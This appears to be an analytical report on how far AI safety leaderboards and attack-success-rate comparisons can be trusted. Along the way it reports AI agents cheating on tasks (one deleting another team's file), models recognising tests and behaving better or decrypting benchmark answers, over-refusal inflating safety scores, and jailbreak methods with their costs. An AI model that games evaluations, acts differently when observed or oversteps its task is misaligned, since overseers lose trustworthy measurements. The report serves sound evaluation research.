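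Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 11. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore score about 21 points too high on average. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

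Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can gain from noise alone by keeping the better score.

The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten. Arena objects that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. It adds that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model. Choosing a version that users actually prefer is an improvement, but a company that tests many versions can still overtake a rival that submits only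 one, even if the rival's models are better on average.

Arena says that every developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, and that in 2025 it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models, more than it helped xAI or OpenAI test. Several of the paper's researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Arena has an interest in defending its ranking.

In its first response, Arena said it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, objected that this doesn't address the selection problem, because a company can decide which model to release after seeing all the scores.

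Arena later planned that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be marked as provisional until it collected 2,000 new votes. If the earlier votes stay in the calculation, the new votes remove only part of the bias. An 11-point gain from 3,000 votes would shrink to about seven points after 2,000 more. A score based only on votes cast after the company made its choice would not have this bias. Singh and colleagues instead want Arena to publish every version's score permanently and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

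## Whether the compared rates measure the same thing

A company that publishes the best of 27 scores and a company that submits a single model each get one number on the leaderboard, but the two numbers measure different things. In safety research, people also compare attack success rates from tests that allowed different numbers of tries or counted success differently.

### What a rate estimates

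Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a research team must specify the relevant requests, what counts as success, what the attacker knows and can do, and how several tries at one request combine into one result.

Chouldechova and colleagues call the requirement that the two probabilities be comparable conceptual coherence. Their trial, which compares two-year survival in one group with three-year survival in the other, fails it. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own probability. A trial that used three-year survival for both groups could still mislead if the hospital lost track of the sickest patients in one group. A safety test has the same problem when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

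Even a trial that meets both conditions shows only which treatment keeps more patients alive for three years. Whether that treatment is better also depends on its side effects and cost. Similarly, using a rate to call one chatbot safer than another requires an argument that the rate reflects safety. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an evaluator could define unsafe behaviour as using the word "hibiscus". The evaluator could then measure it perfectly and rank every chatbot by it without learning anything about safety.

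### How many tries the attacker gets

The most common mismatch is in the number of tries. If each try has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. The probability rises because there are more tries, although the model is no weaker on the last try than on the first.

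Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published comparison of two attack methods on the same model. The new method had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. But the researchers who ran the comparison had collected 392 answers to each request for the new method and picked the one that looked most harmful, while they collected only one answer for the older method. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which method is more effective.

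The new method varied the settings that control how random a model's answers are. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as the answers became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests, but raised it from almost zero to a small chance on many others, and a small chance per answer adds up over 49 answers.

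The number of tries can reverse a safety ranking even if the judge is perfect. Suppose model S has a 1% chance of answering any harmful request on each try, while model T always answers 5% of the requests and never answers the rest. S ranks as safer when each request is tried once, but T ranks as safer when each is tried many times and any answer counts as a failure.

| Tries per request | S's failure rate | T's failure rate |
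|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 6 | 5.9% | 5% |
| 90 | 60% | 5% |

S is safer than T when people ask once and give up, but T is safer when they keep asking. Evaluators can show both results by reporting the rate at several numbers of tries. They can also report what it costs to obtain a harmful answer, as the research organisation FAR.AI does.

Comparisons of attack methods also need a baseline with the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unaltered requests to one model 50 times, with its answers set to vary widely. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one answer as a success. An earlier study gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries each on the same model, and its best method reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference means little. But most of the 17 methods scored below 60%, which suggests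 that much of their success came from the extra tries.

### One set of attacks, three definitions of success

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attack methods on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests. They scored the results in three ways. The first counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the second used a trained classifier, and the third had a language model check whether the answer was specific and convincing.

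One method, based on translation, ranked first of eight by the first definition, with a 96.0% success rate, and last by the third, with 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 answers that their scoring software had selected from one of the models and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Such an answer neither refuses nor helps. The first definition measures whether the model refused, while the third is closer to measuring whether its answer was useful.

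Changing the number of tries reversed the ranking of two other methods. On one model, a method that repeatedly rewrote the request succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 answers per request, while a method based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% with one. When both had at most five answers per request, the rewriting method fell to 16% and the fictional-scenario method rose to 66%.

The study is small, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. Luck in the choice of requests still probably doesn't explain the reversal, because the two gaps are about 3.4 and 5.9 standard errors if we treat the methods' results as independent. More importantly, the researchers also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change. They ran the experiment only once, on one model, and had not checked their third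 evaluator against human labels.

Putting an average rate into the formula tends to overstate the effect of more tries when some requests are much harder than others. If every request had a 32% chance of success per try, five tries would succeed on 85% of them, but the actual figure was 66%.

The ranking of the models was more stable than the ranking of the methods. The three models kept the same order under all three definitions when their rates were averaged over the eight methods.

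| Model | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna | 87% | 28% | 47% |

This is only modest support for the tiers view, because it covers just three models. Comparing across columns would still be a serious mistake, since Llama 2 looks almost as unsafe under the first definition as Vicuna does under the third.

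A good result on one try can also hide a weakness. Llama 2 gave no successful answers to the 50 requests when each was sent once without an attack. When the researchers sent each request 100 times, the strictest evaluator found at least one success for half of them. One of the researchers, reading informally, estimated about 42%.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Most of these tests treat refusing a request as the safe response, which makes sense only if the request is harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the 160 requests behind the comparison of 17 attack methods. The requests were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The researchers judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly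 allowed. A model that refused the one clear violation and answered the other nine would fail 90% of that category, so a ranking on such requests mostly measures how cautious the models are.

A benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmful requests doesn't measure how often they also refuse harmless ones. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Models that did better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on benchmarks that penalise refusing harmless ones. A developer could therefore improve its model's rank on the first kind of benchmark, while lowering it on the second, by making the model more cautious but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

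Indiscriminate caution can even beat real discrimination. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. A program that calls every record unsafe catches all the unsafe ones and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

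F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

The program scores higher than five of the 21 real models, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Averaging accuracy on safe records and accuracy on unsafe records would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety benchmark may also measure general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by giving each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After the benchmark results were put on a common scale, the score was the single weighted combination of them that best separated the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. The paper then calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark,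 with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score meant safer.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written attacks | Resisting attempts to get harmful help | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
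| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability. A developer could improve its scores on those by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

A safety score that correlates highly with capability can still be accurate. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions, and a user who cares about misconceptions benefits whatever the cause. But a buyer then learns little from the safety ranking that a capability ranking wouldn't show. The negative correlations are just as important, because they mean that a more capable model can't be assumed to be safer. For weapons knowledge, the negative correlation is almost true by definition.

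Later work supports the general finding but complicates it. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability benchmarks than to others with the same label. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relation to capability was strongly negative. Accuracy on BBQ, a common measure of bias, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model can miss it because of prejudice or poor reasoning. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

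Desai and colleagues also found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently, with some correlations near or below zero. A buyer therefore can't substitute one for another, though the benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, since "bias" or "refusal" may cover several separate things. Using the same scoring format was a better predictor of similar rankings than claiming to measure the same concept. The main patterns held for models released before and after October 2024, so they aren't confined to the older models that Ren and colleagues studied.

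In agent tests, lack of ability can look like safety. AgentHarm, which Wang and colleagues also audited, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, ranked first of 18 on AgentHarm. But it ranked second to last on a test of resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and it wrongly labeled 96% of R-Judge's safe records unsafe. The AgentHarm score alone doesn't show how much of the model's first place came from refusing tasks and how much from being unable to finish them.

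The evidence is still unsettled on whether more capable agents are less safe. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes early reports from several benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. Wang and colleagues at first saw a similar pattern in fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information. Across 21 models, general knowledge correlated at −0.44 with good behaviour. With 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the relation had changed.

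### Models that recognise a test

A ranking can mislead even when the requests, tries and scoring all match, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which was which. Given one of each at random, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Within each company's range, the newest model did best. (This measure has the same weakness as other rankings. The choice of which models had produced the real conversations could change the order of the 12.)

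*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months in 2026, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. A comparison between the two groups during those months may have compared models that knew they were being tested with models that didn't.

Recognising a test affects a ranking only if it changes some models' behaviour more than others'. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 35 open-weight models with different introductions. Saying that a grader would assess the answer lowered the average rate of compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, and saying that the situation was real lowered it about as much, to 12.2%. Some individual models changed far more. Presenting the request as hypothetical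 raised one model's compliance by 30 points, while an introduction that mentioned grading or real stakes lowered another's by 44. Shifts of that size could easily reorder a leaderboard. However, only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction had a statistically significant effect, and telling a model that the stakes are real is not the same as observing it in real use.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents in tests and in actual use respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. The gap was largest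 for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose themselves, so a ranking based on these tests may partly reflect how well each model infers the evaluator's aim.

Claude Fable 5.2 may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a LessWrong post from November 2026, peralice (2026) added a line to a coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The newer model ranked ahead either way, but its lead doubled from 23 percentage points to 46. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

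Developers publish more about how often models recognise tests than about what difference it makes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to the post, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, so readers can't adjust the safety results to account for them.

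Capability scores can have the same problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained that way does not measure how well the model finds information on the web.

### What a matched comparison can establish

Supporters of the tiers view can reply that these problems limit what a comparison shows but don't make it worthless. If two chatbots face the same requests with the same number of tries, and the judge is equally accurate on both, a large gap shows which one complies less often under those conditions. It is doubtful whether the gap also shows that this chatbot is "safer" in general.

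In *Measuring what Matters*, a review led by the University of Oxford, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They concluded that GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, though some models had probably seen its questions in training. They were less satisfied with the use of its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

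It is hard to tell exactly what many benchmarks measure. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give harmlessness as an example of a concept with no agreed definition. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These judgements are somewhat uncertain because pairs of reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

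The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, adds together two parts, one for mismatched confidence and one that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. Ren and colleagues found that it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, so ranking models by it is almost the same as ranking them by accuracy. A measure of mismatched confidence alone had a correlation of only 0.20. Researchers could still reasonably use the Brier score to compare two ways of improving one model's confidence, as long as neither changed the model's accuracy much. But Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule to hold the model constant would be enough, because researchers have often ignored such rules once a benchmark became popular. They prefer metrics that leave capability out by design.

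Agreement between separate tests can also support a narrow claim about what they measure. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with another test of harmful requests on 19 models and found a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests are meant to measure willingness to help with harm, so the correlation is some evidence that AgentHarm does. AgentHarm's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. A buyer can therefore give AgentHarm some weight when judging whether customers could misuse an agent, but needs a different test to judge whether the agent itself might leak company secrets.

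## How current AI safety rankings stand up to these tests

Buyers who can't run their own tests can consult several public safety rankings. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, covers 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of defeating a model's safeguards. Experts graded companies instead of models for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduces a dashboard that averages results from six tests of risky behaviour. Stanford's HELM project has a safety leaderboard, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists its scores for models from six companies.

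| Ranking | Size | Judge or scoring rule | Combining rule | Published uncertainty | Secure places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, cheating test | 20 models, 25 scenarios | Each run counts as cheating or not | Mean of the scenarios | Wide intervals | Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash far behind the leaders |
| FAR.AI | 4 models, several hundred thousand prompts | An attack must work on over 75% of a domain's requests | Estimated cost of finding such an attack | Only a lower limit for the top two | Top two ahead of bottom two |
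| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators | Letter grades from seven experts | Mean of reviewers, then of six domains | None; individual grades are confidential | Probably the top three ahead of the rest |
| Center for AI Safety | Six tests | Differs by test | Mean of the tests | None with the announced scores | None on the announced scores alone |
| HELM Safety, from the Future of Life Institute | 6 models, five tests | Differs by test | Mean of the tests | None with the listed scores | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ahead of Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1 |

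### Cheating rates from 25 scenarios

Gray Swan tests agents on ordinary tasks that they can appear to complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. In one task, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, followed by three other OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Sol with 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Grok 4.7 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%.

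The lowest scores can come from very few events. With 25 scenarios and five runs of each, a model that cheats only once scores 0.8%, and one that cheats in all five runs of just one scenario scores 4.0%. One scenario could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Faisal gives an interval for one model, Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. It runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points. For comparison, the standard error is largest if every run of a scenario ends the same way, so that the test provides only 25 independent results. With a cheating rate of p,

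largest standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / 25)

For a rate of 4.1%, the maximum standard error is 4.0 points, and the interval for Opus 5.5 implies an error about 42% as large. The next table shows how many standard errors separate some of the models, first with complete clustering and then with errors at 42% of the maximum. Both columns assume that the models' results are independent.

| Pair | Gap in points | Standard errors, complete clustering | Standard errors, as for Opus 5.5 |
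|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Neon | 42.9 | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 | 11.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Only the gap between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Neon is clear in both columns. It would still be about 2.5 standard errors if scenarios in the same environment were so alike that the test had only 11 independent results. The order of the bottom two models is uncertain. Gray Swan publishes results for each model and environment, so comparing two models environment by environment could perhaps reduce the standard errors.

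It is also unclear whether the published interval accounts for clustering, the tendency of runs of the same scenario to give similar results. About 140 independent runs would give an interval of that width. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125, but a score of 4.1% rules out that total, because every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%. Some scenarios presumably have several variants, which would make the total higher. If the total is close to 140, either runs of the same scenario were barely correlated or the interval ignores their correlation and is too narrow. If the total is several times higher, the interval probably does account for clustering.

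The test therefore supports the conclusion that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheat far more in these scenarios than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, but it does not establish that Astra cheats less than Fable.

Cheating rates also depend on what the agents are told. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, which could change a ranking. Each model had only 23 runs under each set of instructions, so some of these increases may be due to chance. The drop in the average rate is much less likely to be due to chance. A cheating rate of 8% for one model on one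 test and 30% for another model on a different test is therefore weak evidence that the first model is more honest.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This protects the ranking, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a scenario's instructions are clear or whether the behaviour it counts as cheating really is cheating. According to Faisal, the company pays for its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

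### A price for defeating safeguards

FAR.AI scores a model's safeguards by the estimated dollar cost of finding a "universal jailbreak" with FAR.AI's tools. A universal jailbreak is an attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four models in several domains, including chemical, biological and cyber threats.

Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5, and finding one that worked in the cyber domain cost $24. Finding an attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. That is at least 240 times the cost for Grok and 46 times the cost for Gemini.

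FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against the two weaker models and none against the two stronger ones. Sampling error is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. Many of the jailbreaks combine the same components, so they are not independent discoveries, but an estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of dozens to change which pair ranked higher.

The top two models can't be ranked against each other, because $14,000 is only a lower limit on the cost of breaking each. One might cost $15,000 to break and the other $15 million. When evaluators find no way to break a model, the limit mainly reflects how much they searched, and a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it. The same problem arises with any chatbot that gives no harmful answers in a test.

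The 75% threshold also matters. If the best attack works on 74% of requests for one model and 76% for another, only the second model counts as having a universal jailbreak, although an attacker would hardly notice the difference. Lowering the threshold to 50% could only reduce the costs or leave them unchanged, and it might separate the top two models. The 75% threshold is suitable for testing whether an attacker can rely on a method for many requests. For someone who needs a single dangerous answer, a measure based on the most dangerous requests would be more relevant.

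FAR.AI calls its result a floor and says that a model with no universal jailbreak is not certified secure. It tested a representative set of attacks and held some back. The headline costs assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Expertise helped more against some models than others, so the relative costs might be different for a skilled attacker. The leaderboard is good evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had much weaker safeguards than the other two models in July 2026, but a buyer can't tell from it whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to break, or whether either was hard enough to break.

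### Letter grades from seven reviewers

The AI Safety Index relies on expert grades rather than test items in the usual sense. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whistleblower policies, outside testing and benchmark results. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six domains, although not every expert graded every domain. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

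| Company | Score | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Readers can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed because the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute mentions some disagreement in its summary. On governance, for example, some reviewers found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported.

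A rough calculation shows which places are at risk. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a company typically differ from the average by 0.7, the distance from a C to a B−. If the disagreements are independent, the standard error is about 0.14 for each company's overall score and about 0.20 for the gap between two companies. Google DeepMind would lead Meta by more than three standard errors, Anthropic would lead OpenAI by slightly less than two, and OpenAI would lead Google DeepMind by about 1.3. If the reviewers agreed more closely, more of the ranking would be secure.

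The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not secure under any realistic assumption. If one of four reviewers raised a single domain grade from a C to a B, a company's overall score would rise by about 0.04, four times the gap between these two. Z.ai ranks higher even though Alibaba Cloud has a better letter grade for governance and the same grade in the other five domains, so Z.ai's lead must come from numerical differences too small to change a letter grade.

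The order at the top of the list depends less on how the domains are weighted than the order lower down. Anthropic's grade is at least as good as OpenAI's in every domain, OpenAI's is at least as good as Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind's is better than Meta's. OpenAI leads in risk assessment, but by too little to change the letter grade. Lower down, Meta got a D− for current harms, the domain that includes benchmark results and real incidents, while Alibaba Cloud got a C−. Judging by the letters, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if that domain had about 40% of the weight instead of a sixth.

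The grades also depend on a rounding rule. The institute's table rounds each company's score down to a letter grade. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the table, although the accompanying text calls it a C+. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead, six of the nine grades would rise. Anthropic would have a B−, and only Mistral would fail. The companies' order would stay the same, but two of the index's main findings, that nobody scored above a C+ and that three companies failed, would change.

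The index also partly measures disclosure. The five companies that answered the institute's survey hold the top five places. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives reviewers more to credit, and taking part in the survey is itself an indicator. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not respond, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Reviewers also criticised its products for real harms, so the missing survey can't be the whole explanation. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could reject that policy position and still test its models thoroughly.

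The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of these limits. It says it can't always distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, and the reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements. The index supports the conclusion that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented more safety work than the other six companies, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's latest model is less likely than OpenAI's to give a particular user a harmful answer.

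MLCommons also uses grades in AILuminate, but for models. Grades avoid ranking nearly equal systems within the same band, but can still separate nearly equal systems on either side of a boundary. If the boundary were 2% harmful answers, systems with rates of 1.9% and 2.1% would get different grades, and the judge's mistakes, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of uncertainty, could move either system across it. A clearly better grade is evidence of fewer harmful answers to single messages like those in the benchmark, but not evidence about long conversations or agents with tools.

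### Averages of unlike tests

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard scores models on a Risk Index from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. When the center announced it, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first with 33.6 and Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth. The center tests all the models itself, which avoids many of the mismatches that arise when readers compare figures from different papers.

The index is the mean of six scores that measure very different things:

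- usefulness for answering biology questions that could also help with weapons
- vulnerability to attacks on safeguards
- overconfidence on hard academic questions
- willingness to give deliberately false answers under pressure
- strategic deception in text-based scenarios
- intentionally harmful actions in text-based adventure games

Each score makes up a sixth of the Risk Index, so if a model's overconfidence score fell by 30 points and nothing else changed, its Risk Index would fall by five. A buyer choosing a model for research might welcome that improvement, but it wouldn't make the model any harder to misuse. A model can also get a better biology score by knowing less, since that makes it less useful to an attacker.

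The announcement gives no uncertainty interval for the 33.6 and no scores for the models ranked below it, so it doesn't show whether first place was secure. It supports the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average on these six tests, but not that Opus was the safest on each of them or is safer than models released since. The Center for AI Safety also reports that Anthropic's own audit found Opus 4.5 somewhat vulnerable to certain attacks, and that the model showed a tendency towards dishonesty and towards recognising tests.

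HELM Safety is also an average, and its component scores show how much one test can contribute to it. Scores go up to 1, and higher scores mean safer models.

| Model | Average | HarmBench | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
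| Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.95 |

The first three columns are from the Future of Life Institute, and the last leaves out HarmBench. HarmBench scores range from 0.40 to 0.98, while every model scores at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests, which include a set of simple safety questions and a test of bias. Without HarmBench, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tie, and Gemini 2.5 Pro trails them by a quarter of a point out of 100.

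HELM's ranking averages five tests, but its order comes almost entirely from HarmBench. It therefore shares that benchmark's weaknesses, including that results on copyright requests can depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ordinary sampling error is unlikely to explain the large gap between the top two models and the bottom two. But the 0.01 difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes entirely from HarmBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick have the same published average. HELM's scores support a broad division between models that resist HarmBench's requests and models that often don't, but not the claim that GPT-5 is safer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 across all five tests.

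### Where the rankings agree

The six models in the HELM Safety table also have scores on AIR-Bench, another Stanford test. Its requests follow the risk categories in government regulations and company policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) reports scores of 0.93 for GPT-5, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick, 0.48 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.40 for Grok-4. This is the same order as on HELM Safety, once the component scores break the tie between Gemini and Llama. Two unrelated orderings of six models would have a 1 in 720 chance of matching.

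That is good evidence that the broad order did not depend on one particular set of requests. But both benchmarks come from the same project and largely measure whether models refuse harmful requests, so they may share errors. The top place is also less secure than the agreement suggests, because leaving out system and operational risks, one of AIR-Bench's four risk groups, reverses the top two. GPT-5 scored 0.98 in that group and Claude scored 0.81, but Claude averaged 0.93 across the other three groups, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5.

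Company rankings show a similar division. Both HELM benchmarks, the AI Safety Index and FAR.AI's leaderboard all put Anthropic and OpenAI in the first two places, Google third and xAI last when only those four companies are compared. FAR.AI's result adds the most, because it comes from different testers and a different measure. The index is less independent because its reviewers use results from both HELM benchmarks and the Center for AI Safety's tests as evidence, so its agreement with them shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

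When more companies are included, rankings of how models behave differ from rankings of how companies are run. Alibaba Cloud's model scored 0.79 on AIR-Bench, third among eight companies and ahead of Google's. The AI Safety Index ranks Alibaba Cloud sixth of nine, partly because it has not published a safety framework. Among the eight companies in both rankings, five of the 28 pairs are in opposite orders, for a Kendall's tau of 0.64. The benchmark tested models from 2025 and the index uses evidence up to June 2026, so some of the disagreement may also reflect changes over time.

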